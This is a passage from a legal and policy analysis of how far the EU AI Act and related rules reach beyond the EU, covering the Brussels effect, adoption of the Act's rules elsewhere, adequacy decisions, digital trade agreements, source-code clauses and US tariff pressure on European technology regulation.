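Even when a rule clearly covers a company, a court or regulator has to decide how far its order should extend. The Court of Justice considered this in two internet cases in 2019.

In *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17), the French data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove links from every version of its search engine worldwide when people had won the right to have links about them removed. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* explains that the Court declined to hold that the GDPR always requires worldwide removal, noting how differently countries balance privacy against freedom of information. Google had to remove the links from all its member-state versions and at least seriously discourage EU users from reaching them through other versions. The Court left national authorities free to order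 worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. In 2020 France's highest administrative court annulled the fine because no French legislation gave CNIL the power to order removal beyond the EU.

*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18) began with a Facebook post insulting Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. Austrian courts found the post defamatory, and the Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how far an order to remove it could extend. The Court of Justice held that the EU's E-Commerce Directive set no territorial limit on such orders. A national court could order Facebook to remove identical posts and posts with essentially the same meaning worldwide, as long as the order complied with international law.

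In both cases, EU law allowed but did not require a worldwide order, and left the choice to national courts and authorities. The AI Act gives the Commission less room to act against a model worldwide, because the Act defines making a model available in terms of the EU market. On the most natural reading, an order to withdraw a model would therefore leave the developer free to keep selling it in Brazil.

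### The US rule that follows the item

The foreign direct product rule, part of the US Export Administration Regulations, can apply to goods that are never sold in the United States. It can require a US export licence for an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. If a factory in Taiwan uses American machines to make an advanced chip for a customer in China, the sale can need permission from the US Commerce Department, even if the chip never passes through the United States and neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

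By Scott's definition this is closer to extraterritorial application than to territorial extension, because no part of the sale takes place in the United States. The United States justifies the rule by pointing out that the technology came from there. To escape the rule, a chipmaker would have to replace its American tools, which may be impossible, whereas a company can escape the AI Act's model rules by leaving the EU market. The United States can also stop a foreign company that breaks the rule from getting more American technology. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over hard drives it had sold to the Chinese company Huawei in breach of the rule.

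In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the method to AI models. Its rule would have required a US licence to export the weights of certain closed models to many countries. The requirement would also have covered models trained outside the United States on advanced chips subject to US controls. It applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

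### Sovereignty and effects

The sovereignty objection is that people should live under laws made by their own government. A company in India or the United States has no vote in the EU, yet may have to change what it does at home to satisfy an EU regulator, even where its own government has chosen different rules. Scott notes that the EU itself has criticised the United States for both extraterritorial laws and territorial extension.

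The EU can answer that it only sets conditions for access to its own market, as it did with the airlines. Ryngaert's *Whither Territoriality* (2014) is sceptical and argues that the EU nominally relies on territory when it sets market conditions for foreign goods and services. His criticism has force where leaving the market would be ruinous, since a business that is formally free to leave may then have no real choice.

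A better reply is that a government may protect its own population from harm caused by conduct abroad. The Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in *Intel v Commission* (2017), a competition case that partly concerned Intel's dealings with the computer maker Lenovo in China. EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. These conditions matter because almost anything a large company does has some effect in other countries.

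For frontier AI, an effects test could support a broader scope clause than the one the EU wrote. A model never sold in the EU could help criminals shut down a hospital in Lyon, but the model's developer would have no duties under the EU's rules for AI models unless the Commission's reading of internal use applies.

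## Market pressure: firms that comply worldwide and legislatures that copy

The AI Act's rules on AI models leave a developer free to sell a different model outside the EU. But companies have applied EU rules in countries where no law required it, and some legislatures have later passed similar laws of their own. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offered a theory of both in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), arguing that the EU can spread its standards without international institutions or the cooperation of other governments.

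Lawyers call it the de facto Brussels effect when companies choose to follow an EU rule worldwide, and the de jure effect when other governments put a similar rule into their own law.

### Five conditions, and how each can fail

Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, targets that cannot easily move away, and products that a company cannot easily make in separate versions.

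Leaving a large market is expensive for a firm. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a forecast written while the AI Act was still a draft, estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market for AI. A firm still has reason to leave if compliance costs more than its EU sales bring in. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a rule will spread abroad this way only if some companies sell both inside and outside the EU. EU rules on chemicals spread because the chemical industry is global, but EU rules on metals did not, because that industry is mostly regional.

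The regulator must be able to write workable rules and catch companies that break them. If the AI Office could not tell a thorough safety test from a poor one, developers could neglect their testing duty even inside the EU, and there would be no real compliance to spread abroad.

EU rules must also be stricter than other countries' rules on at least one point, or companies have nothing to change. The rules must be compatible too, since one product cannot satisfy two laws that contradict each other. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, judged the AI Act strict enough for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. For most other AI systems, the Act requires little or nothing beyond disclosure, and some governments have proposed requiring more.

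Consumers rarely move to another country to escape a product rule, but investors do move their money. A hedge fund that dislikes an EU rule on derivatives can trade elsewhere. AI developers can move too, but a developer that moves its training from Paris to Texas must still comply with the AI Act if it sells the model in France.

The fifth condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, fails when a company can cheaply make a separate version of its product for the EU. After the driver-assistance rules that applied in Europe changed in 2018, Tesla responded with a software update that restricted Autopilot there but not in other countries.

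### The company's choice in numbers

A company facing a strict EU rule can leave the EU, sell a separate version there, or sell the strict version everywhere. Four quantities decide which is best:

- *R* is the company's margin in the EU before it pays for the new rule.
- *C* is the cost of complying in the EU.
- *S* is the cost of keeping a second version for the rest of the world.
- *L* is what the company loses elsewhere by selling the strict version there too.

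The company earns nothing if it leaves, *R* − *C* − *S* if it offers two versions, and *R* − *C* − *L* if it offers one strict version. It therefore stays if *R* is greater than *C* plus the smaller of *S* and *L*. If it stays, it complies worldwide when *L* is less than *S*.

Suppose that *C* = 5, *S* = 4 and *L* = 2, in millions of euros. Selling one version costs 7 (*C* + *L*) and selling two costs 9 (*C* + *S*), so the company stays in the EU if its margin there is above 7, and it complies worldwide. If *L* rises to 6, perhaps because customers in Asia dislike the strict version, selling one version costs 11 and selling two still costs 9. The company then stays only if its EU margin is above 9, and it sells two versions. A company with a margin of 8 would stay in the first case and leave in the second, although neither the EU rule nor the EU market had changed.

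In Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis, *S*, the cost of a second version, includes duplicate engineering, separate paperwork, and some way of telling which customers are in the EU. *L*, the loss elsewhere, includes lost sales and running costs that grow with the number of customers, such as staff who review the system's decisions. *L* can even be negative. In Australia and New Zealand, the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules, serves as a sign of quality, so a compliant product may sell better there.

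A company can also launch late. Suppose *R* = 8 and *L* = 6, so launching in the EU immediately would lose 1. If waiting six months costs 1 in lost sales but cuts *C* from 5 to 2, because the company learns what the regulator expects, a late launch earns 8 − 1 − 2 − 4 = 1, which is better than leaving or launching immediately.

The same comparison explains a disagreement about chatbots. The AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written about the draft, predicted that most websites would show this notice worldwide because adding it is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, because showing it only to visitors from the EU is also trivial. *S* and *L* are both tiny here, so the outcome depends on whether customers elsewhere like or dislike the notice.

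### What companies did under the GDPR

The best evidence for the de facto effect comes from data protection. Crum reports that Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards for their global markets, and that many websites outside Europe began asking visitors for consent to cookies. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a Princeton student's 2019 thesis, which found that 58% of popular websites offered users in the United States both the GDPR right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service.

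That is a high figure for rights that US federal law did not require, though 42% of the sites did not offer both. Some of the sites that did may have been preparing for California's privacy law, passed in 2018, which gave people similar rights. The GDPR inspired that law, so the EU still had some influence, but those sites would have been responding to a legal duty in California rather than to market pressure from the EU.

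The GDPR is an imperfect guide to the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that companies collect data at the start of the production process, so a company that wants two sets of privacy rules may have to run two data systems from then on. They call this "early forking" and contrast it with late changes, such as an on-screen notice, that cost little to make in only one region. The GDPR also covers any company that monitors people in the EU, which gives more companies a reason to adopt its standards as a general policy.

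### Which duties follow a frontier model everywhere

Training is the most expensive step to duplicate for a frontier model. A developer that has trained one model can put different filters, prices and release dates around it in different countries. The AI Act's duties therefore differ in how easily a developer can confine their effects to the EU:

| Duty | What it attaches to | Can the developer confine it to the EU? |
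|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Choice of training data | Only by training another model or staying out of the EU |
| Public summary of training content | A published document | No, anyone can read it |
| Technical documentation | Records kept for regulators | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Documents for customers | Yes, but sharing it with everyone is cheap |
| Evaluation | The trained model | No, the results describe the same model everywhere |
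| Risk mitigation | Partly the model, partly its release | In part |
| Cybersecurity | The model's parameters and the servers that hold them | Hardly |
| Incident reporting | Reports to regulators | Yes |

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of a duty with worldwide effect. A thief gets the same model whether he copies the parameters from a server in Virginia or one in Ireland, so guarding only the Irish copy would make little sense. Copyright works in a similar way. If a developer respects an EU publisher's refusal to let its books be used for training, those books are missing from the model that customers in Japan use.

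An evaluation done for one region can also reveal problems with products sold elsewhere. If tests for the AI Office show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer then knows this about the model it sells in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that companies may then feel compelled to fix the problem globally, especially if a US court could later ask what they knew. They also see a perverse incentive for companies worried about such lawsuits to keep their EU products separate, so that faults found in those products do not count as evidence about the US ones.

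Risk mitigation is the duty that matters most for safety, and a developer can confine much of it to the EU. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests near the end of development, when a second variant still costs fairly little, and it can switch filters on or off by country. But it would have to test and maintain each variant, and removing a safeguard against weapons for Americans only would cause a scandal. Developers are more tempted to limit a safeguard to the EU when it irritates ordinary users or slows down the product.

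A developer can also limit the effect of all these duties to the EU by releasing a model elsewhere first. If it sells the model in the United States in March and in the EU in September, it can finish some of the work for the AI Office over the summer, after Americans have started using the model. EU rules would then do little to make the American release safer.

### The predictions of 2022 and what developers have done since

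Siegmann and Anderljung thought the de facto effect was especially likely for large US technology companies with high-risk systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought it less likely for government uses and credit scoring, where markets are already regional. Among the draft's requirements for high-risk systems, they expected those on risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread most easily.

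They were more cautious about foundation models, as general-purpose models were then commonly called, because the draft had no rules for them. They thought an effect was likely for some of these models, depending on whether the final Act covered them and whether compliance required changes early in training. The final Act covers them, and Almada and Radu think a Brussels effect is likely. They argue that few companies can afford to train such models, so the smaller companies that build on them cannot easily make versions just for the EU. Even the large developers may find a separate EU version too expensive.

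Large US developers have so far stayed in the EU, as predicted, despite the threat of fines since August 2026. Most of them have signed the Code of Practice. But staying does not show that a company complies worldwide. These companies sell models under the same names in Europe and the United States, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards are the same in both places.

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first versions of their company-wide frameworks for assessing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. So although the frameworks look like worldwide compliance with the Code, the EU did not cause the companies to write them. It may, however, have made the frameworks harder to abandon.

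Some companies have varied their products by region or delayed releases. Meta's licence for Llama 4 excluded EU users. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on the web, in July 2025, but initially withheld it from the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Switzerland had no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act may not have been the reason for the delay.

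All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties for models began to apply in August 2025, so they are weak evidence about those duties. They do show that AI companies can withhold a product from the EU for months and still do business there. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected such behaviour under the Digital Markets Act, and they thought most of that law would have no strong worldwide effect.

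The most optimistic recent figure comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed almost 3,000 companies' statements about AI. Nearly half of the companies that mention the AI Act have headquarters outside the EU, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. But a company may mention a law because it complies, expects to comply, or wants to warn investors about the cost. The figure also counts only companies that mention the Act, so it does not show how many companies worldwide pay attention to it. According to the same article, some US firms have responded to EU technology laws by changing only their European services.

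### How company practice is supposed to become law

Bradford's theory links the two forms of the effect through lobbying. Suppose a US company already follows an EU rule worldwide. A new American law with different requirements would force it to change its product again, while a law copied from the EU would cost it almost nothing. The copied law would also impose new costs on American rivals that do not sell in Europe. The company therefore has two reasons to ask Congress for the EU version.

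The argument is plausible, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear reported example. European companies subject to an EU environmental management scheme worked with environmental groups to promote it abroad, and in 1996 the International Organization for Standardization adopted a similar standard, ISO 14001. Even this example does not fully fit the theory, because ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard, not a national law. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft have called for US privacy legislation similar to the GDPR, but Siegmann and Anderljung could not tell whether the three companies seriously lobbied for it.

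California provides better examples. Its car emission standards spread to US federal law and to other countries, partly because manufacturers that already met them preferred a single rule. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought an EU-style AI law would most likely reach US federal law through the states. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. These requirements resemble the Code of Practice, but also what the companies were already doing.

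Every count of copied laws is uncertain because two legislatures may pass similar laws when they face the same problem or borrow from the same third source. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest checking which law came first and then tracing the influence, for example through drafts and statements by legislators. In Brazil, the member of parliament responsible for an early AI bill said the EU's efforts were the main inspiration for the proposed changes.

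Governments may also copy an EU law without any pressure from companies. They may think it is a good law, or adopt it through international standards. They may also want something in return, such as an adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU to a country with similar data protection.

### Which countries have copied the AI Act

Few countries had copied the Act by 2025, according to Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, which works on relations between Europe and the United States. Peru had passed two AI laws that echoed the EU's approach, though analysts doubted that it had the means to enforce them. Bologa found only two other countries, Canada and Brazil, drafting similar frameworks.

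Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Brazil's Senate approved its bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, after industry lobbying had weakened some of the rules for high-risk systems. The Senate's text includes extra duties for general-purpose systems with "systemic risk", a term used in the EU's AI Act. If the bill became law in that form, Brazil would have copied part of the EU's rules for frontier models as well as its rules for high-risk uses. Peru's main AI law, from 2023, sets out principles and has no specific duties for frontier models.

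South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, follows the EU's model more loosely. CEPA notes that it shares the EU's language of risk and transparency but requires no third-party audit before launch and caps fines at 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU can fine a frontier developer hundreds of millions of euros. South Korea's law does, however, require developers of frontier models to assess and reduce risks once training exceeds a compute threshold, which the government set at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure.

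Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that also sets duties according to risk. Its risk levels apply to AI systems, so it has more in common with the EU's rules for high-risk uses than with those for frontier models.

CEPA found that the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches, mostly guidance, existing laws or voluntary frameworks. Switzerland had decided to adjust its existing laws to fit a Council of Europe treaty on AI. Norway was adopting the AI Act itself, but a treaty with the EU brings much EU law into Norway, so its adoption of the Act is poor evidence of market pressure.

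The number of countries that have copied the AI Act therefore depends on what "copying" means. Peru and Vietnam have passed laws with some of the Act's structure, South Korea has borrowed some of its ideas, and Brazil's parliament is considering a closely related bill. South Korea is the only one of these countries where a duty for frontier models is in force, and its compute threshold differs from the EU's.

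CEPA gives three reasons why few governments have copied the Act. It is hard to copy because it combines product safety checks, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. The EU moved ahead of international talks on AI, so other governments had not yet agreed on what they wanted. Companies also bear much of the cost before they launch a product, which puts off governments that hope to build an AI industry.

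The AI Act offers no reward to a country that copies it, which may matter as much. By contrast, a country that improved its data protection could hope for easier data transfers from the EU. Data protection law also had much longer to spread. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on it in 1981 and the EU adopted a directive in 1995, more than twenty years before the GDPR took effect.

### What copying could do to rights

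Almada and Radu accept that the AI Act may spread but doubt that this would always be good. Their argument starts from the EU's lack of a general power to pass laws to protect fundamental rights. The EU therefore based the Act mainly on its power to harmonise rules for the internal market and used a method from product safety law.

Product safety law treats a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works reasonably well for a machine that might injure someone, but damage to a person's dignity is harder to quantify. Small harms can also add up, so thousands of automated decisions that each disadvantage a job applicant only slightly can exclude a whole group from good jobs. Private standards bodies supply much of the detail, and their engineers turn legal principles into technical requirements with little public involvement.

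Almada and Radu call the result a "Brussels side-effect". A government with few AI experts might copy the Act and assume it had dealt with the threat to rights. Companies might treat a certificate of compliance as proof that a system is fair. They argue that the EU could even make the problem harder to fix, because it pressed for the Council of Europe's AI treaty to follow the Act's approach when that treaty could have filled some of the gaps.

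Whether copying the AI Act does harm depends on what a country would otherwise have done. If it had no AI law, a copy might still improve protection. The copy would do harm only if it displaced something better or persuaded legislators that no further protection was needed. Other countries do not share the limits on the EU's powers, as Almada and Radu acknowledge, so they can copy the product rules and add stronger rights. Few legislatures have copied the Act so far, which also limits the damage.

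The objection is weaker for frontier models. The Code of Practice requires firms to assess risks that include help with weapons and cyberattacks, and testing a product for dangerous capabilities works better for these risks than for discrimination. The likelihood and severity of such harm are still very difficult to estimate.

### The EU also learns from others

Crum questions the assumption that rules spread mainly from Brussels. He draws on "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which several governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution. Each tries its own approach, watches the results elsewhere, and copies what seems to work. Their rules may become more alike over time but can stay different where local conditions differ.

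Crum argues that AI fits this description better than data protection did. Privacy law had a long history before the internet, whereas governments are still unsure what the main dangers of AI are. He also thinks companies may welcome some AI regulation, because customers will not trust their products without it. He doubts that a few large companies will dominate AI as they do internet platforms. This last argument is weaker for frontier models, since training one requires so much computing power.

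Some evidence suggests that the EU has followed others. California required some bots to identify themselves in 2018, years before the AI Act did the same for chatbots. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and EU negotiators agreed on their own compute threshold that December. This sequence makes it hard to treat the EU as the only source of compute thresholds, though it does not prove that the EU copied the idea. South Korea's threshold matches the American number.

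The EU also responds to pressure from abroad, which is different from learning. Crum reports that the Commission considered pausing parts of the AI Act in 2025 after the US government and European companies and politicians objected. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so countries that wanted to see how those rules worked before copying them must wait until at least December 2027.

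## Trade agreements and market-access decisions as carriers and as brakes

The EU rewards countries whose data protection is close to its own with adequacy decisions, which let personal data flow to them freely. Governments also attach rules to market access through digital trade agreements and through mutual recognition agreements, under which each side accepts the other's product tests. Trade law can also hold regulation back by limiting what a government may demand of foreign companies, and the United States has used tariffs to discourage digital rules it dislikes.

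### Adequacy decisions

Under Article 45 of the GDPR, the Commission examines the foreign country's data protection law, police and intelligence agencies' access to data, the remedies open to individuals, and whether an independent authority enforces the rules. It then obtains an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national data protection authorities, and puts a draft decision to a vote of member state representatives. It must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

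The foreign law must be "essentially equivalent" to EU law, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU renews post-Brexit data decision* (2025) explains, but it need not copy the GDPR's wording. Japan kept its own law and added binding rules for data from the EU before the Commission approved it in 2019.

The EU's Court of Justice can strike down an adequacy decision, and it has done so twice in cases that began with a complaint by Max Schrems. In 2013 Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection authority that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could search it. The authority refused to investigate because the Commission had decided in 2000 that companies in a scheme called Safe Harbour protected data adequately. In *Schrems I* (2015) the Court struck down that decision. It held that national authorities must examine such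 complaints, that only the Court could declare an adequacy decision invalid, and that "adequate" protection meant protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU.

The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until 2020, when the Court struck it down in *Schrems II*. The Court found that US law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to go to court. President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that restricted surveillance and created a review court for complaints from abroad, and in 2023 the Commission adopted a new decision allowing data transfers. The United States changed the rules for its intelligence agencies to keep data flowing, although no EU institution could have ordered it to do so. The EU's General Court upheld the 2023 decision in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

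The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and in 2021 the Commission granted it adequacy decisions with an expiry date. In 2025 Parliament loosened some of the British rules. The Commission extended the old decisions by six months to study the changes, then on 19 December 2025 renewed them until 27 December 2031. eucrim's *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK* notes that the Commission must keep monitoring British law until then. The 2021 decision left out data used for UK immigration control, after a London court found the British rules on such data unlawful. The renewed decision includes it, according to ICO's *The UK GDPR*.

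Britain is therefore free to depart from EU data law, but if it went too far it would risk losing the Commission's permission to receive personal data from the EU. That permission gives the Commission leverage because the GDPR restricts exports of personal data unless some safeguard is in place. The AI Act has no similar restriction that a foreign government could get lifted by passing a good enough law.

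### Why accepting a certificate is not adopting a rule

Many products need an independent test before a company may sell them. Under the EU's mutual recognition agreement with Australia, an Australian laboratory can test certain machines against EU requirements, and EU authorities accept its certificate. The manufacturer saves the cost of a second test in Europe. The agreement does not change Australia's rules for machines sold in Australia.

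Article 39 of the AI Act allows the same arrangement for AI. If the EU has an agreement with a third country, a testing body there may do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. The testing body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

This would help few AI companies, because the Act requires an outside assessment only for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI built into medical devices that need one anyway. The Act provides no certificate for frontier models. A laboratory in Singapore could test a model for dangerous capabilities, and the developer could put the results in its report to the AI Office, but the office would not have to accept them.

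A government can go further and admit goods built to another country's standards. In the White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia promises to admit, without further tests, American goods that comply with US or international standards. The United States makes no matching promise. American standards then have effect in Malaysia for American products, though Malaysian manufacturers need not follow them. The clause covers goods, so it could apply to a robot but probably not to a chatbot on an American server.

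*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses "regulatory interoperability" to mean deliberate overlap between countries' rules, including the use of the same standards in different national laws. Such overlap would make certificates easier to exchange. Someone would still have to write the common standard first, and there is no settled standard for testing frontier models.

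### What the EU's digital trade agreements require on AI

The EU's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore, which entered into force in February 2026 (European Commission, 2026), deals with AI in two places. Article 14 names AI as an area for cooperation. Article 5 bans most requirements to keep data inside one country, and a footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the aims that can justify an exception.

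Neither provision obliges Singapore or the EU to regulate AI, so Singapore, which has no general AI law, does not need to pass one to comply with the agreement. On personal data, however, Article 6 provides that each side "shall adopt or maintain a legal framework". Singapore would therefore breach the agreement if it repealed its data protection law.

The EU has also signed a digital trade agreement with South Korea. The version that the Council of the EU published in November 2025 forbids either side to require government approval before data leaves the country. Under a footnote, each government may still require AI products and services to be certified before they are sold or used on its territory, but neither has to. The agreement still needed the European Parliament's consent after signature, according to EEAS's *EU and the Republic of Korea sign landmark Digital Trade Agreement*.

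Singapore, New Zealand and Chile went slightly further in their Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020. They "shall endeavour" to promote governance frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI. This is still a legal duty, but a government that publishes voluntary guidelines has very likely met it.

### WTO rules on technical barriers

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) limits how governments may regulate products. A product rule may not treat imports worse than similar domestic goods. It may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim such as safety, taking into account the risks of not achieving that aim. Governments must also notify other WTO members of draft rules that could significantly affect trade and give them time to comment. The EU notified its draft AI Act in 2021.

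Where an international standard exists, governments must base their rules on it unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aim. In 2002 the EU lost a case on this point to Peru, which sold a Pacific species of sardine. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, although an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines".

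The TBT Agreement covers goods, so the EU's rules for a surgical robot that uses AI have to pass these tests. A model that runs in Virginia and is used by a customer in Lyon is more likely to count as a service. A separate WTO agreement covers services, and many of its duties depend on what each government promised for each sector. In Article 23 of their digital trade agreement, the EU and Singapore promise to try to cooperate on standards for some digital services, but they do not extend the TBT Agreement's binding limits to those services.

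Even if those limits applied, the AI Act's duty to test frontier models would probably survive a challenge. It applies equally to French and American developers, its aim is legitimate, and there is no international standard for the EU to ignore. A foreign government would have a better case against a narrower demand, such as an AI Office requirement to repeat expensive tests that a competent regulator abroad had already checked.

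### Would a source-code clause block a safety evaluation?

Companies fear that if a government demands their source code, the instructions that programmers write, it may pass the code to local competitors. Many trade agreements now forbid such demands.

Two of the best-known clauses are in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) and in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that now includes the UK but not the United States. Article 19.16 of the USMCA provides that no party "shall require the transfer of, or access to, a source code" as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software owned by someone from another party. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP is similar but covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The exceptions for regulators vary:

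| Agreement | What a government may not demand as a condition of market access | What a regulator may still demand |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software | Changes to the code; no express right to inspect it |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it | Access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action |
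| EU–Singapore, Article 11 | Source code | Access before or after sale, to enforce laws with a legitimate public aim |
| US–Malaysia, Article 3.4 | Source code, a particular technology, or "other proprietary knowledge" | Source code and algorithms for a specific investigation |

Suppose a Canadian law barred OpenAI from selling a new model in Canada until a Canadian regulator had evaluated it. The regulator could send the model dangerous requests and record its answers without seeing source code, so the USMCA clause would not apply. The regulator could also ask for OpenAI's own test results.

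On an ordinary reading, the model's weights are not source code, because they are numbers produced by training rather than instructions written by a programmer. OpenAI might still object that the regulator was demanding source code if it asked for a copy of them. The USMCA also protects algorithms, but only those "expressed in" source code. No trade panel has ruled on whether these clauses cover weights.

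The software used to train the model is clearly source code. Canada could demand it for a "specific" examination, a word that suggests the examination must concern a particular case. A standing order to hand over the training code of every new model would therefore be easier to challenge, though the clause would not affect most of an evaluation.

Malaysia has accepted a broader restriction that also covers "other proprietary knowledge". That phrase could easily include model weights, but the exception for investigations mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. If Malaysia copied the European Commission's power to evaluate models and demanded an American company's weights before a release, the company could argue that the restriction prohibited the demand and that the exception didn't apply.

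The EU's clause is more favourable to regulators. It expressly preserves their right to obtain source code before or after a product goes on sale, including for conformity assessment, and its legitimate aims again include safe and trustworthy AI. The consumer organisation BEUC (2025) nevertheless warned that the agreement with Singapore could limit the EU's ability to enforce the AI Act. EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* argues that the exceptions must pass trade-law proportionality tests, which could make oversight "difficult or even impossible".

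"Impossible" seems too strong, because the exception is so broad. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, is right that Singapore could ask a panel to decide whether a particular demand fell within the exception, and a cautious regulator might ask for less to avoid a panel. But the clause protects only software owned by people or companies from Singapore. The EU has no trade agreement with the United States that contains such a clause, so the clause does not restrict what the AI Office can demand from OpenAI or Anthropic.

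In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for one of these clauses in WTO negotiations, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies. The Trump administration has since put one in its agreement with Malaysia.

### American pressure on foreign digital rules

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose taxes and regulations burdened American technology companies. In June Canada gave way and dropped its digital services tax, which applied to the revenue of large online companies, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over the tax.

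In its October 2025 agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies or adopt other measures that discriminate against American digital services. It must also consult the United States before entering a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Cambodia made a similar promise on taxes, and Regfollower reports that Thailand did too. None of the three countries had such a tax, so they had nothing to repeal, but they gave up the option of introducing one.

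A Malaysian law that required safety tests of every frontier model would not obviously discriminate against American companies. But those companies might argue that it did in practice, since they develop most of the models it would cover. Malaysia would then have to weigh the law against its access to the American market, even if its legal position was good.

In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic, and the United States capped its tariffs on most EU goods at 15%. The statement required no change to the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that the EU's digital laws were not negotiable.

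But days after the statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits on countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative, the government's trade office, threatened to restrict European service companies in retaliation for EU digital regulation. It named the French developer Mistral AI as one example.

The main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The Trade Representative investigates a foreign practice, takes comments, and can impose tariffs if it finds the practice unreasonable or discriminatory and a burden on American commerce. In July 2026, members of Congress asked for an investigation of the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Later that month, Trump said the United States would investigate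 the EU over its fines on technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). That investigation had apparently not begun by late November, when a strongly partisan opinion column in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to open it.

In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, which had pushed many governments into deals. The administration has been rebuilding them under Section 301, and on 25 November it announced findings against 14 economies for excess manufacturing capacity. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026) lists proposed tariffs of up to 15% for the EU and 18% for Malaysia, with hearings in January 2027. National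 Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) adds that those rates could rise to 20% and 25% if the United States finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory.

Although the findings concern factories rather than digital rules, the United States could use a higher tariff rate for unsatisfactory commitments to punish a country that broke a promise about digital regulation, if it chose to count that promise among those commitments. The Commission rejected the findings and said it expected any tariff to respect the 15% ceiling (Frankl, 2026, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*).

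So far American pressure has not stopped the Commission from applying its new powers over frontier models to American companies. A smaller economy that sells much of what it makes to the United States would find such pressure harder to resist.

### How governments enforce these agreements

If Singapore thinks the EU has broken their digital trade agreement, it must first ask for consultations. If these fail, it can take the dispute to an arbitration panel under the two sides' free trade agreement. If the losing side does not comply with the ruling, the other can suspend trade benefits of similar value. The panel decides whether a government kept its commitments, but it cannot inspect or fine a company.

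WTO disputes follow a similar path, but the organisation's appeal body has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can prevent a binding result by appealing to a body with no members, unless it has agreed to another form of appeal.

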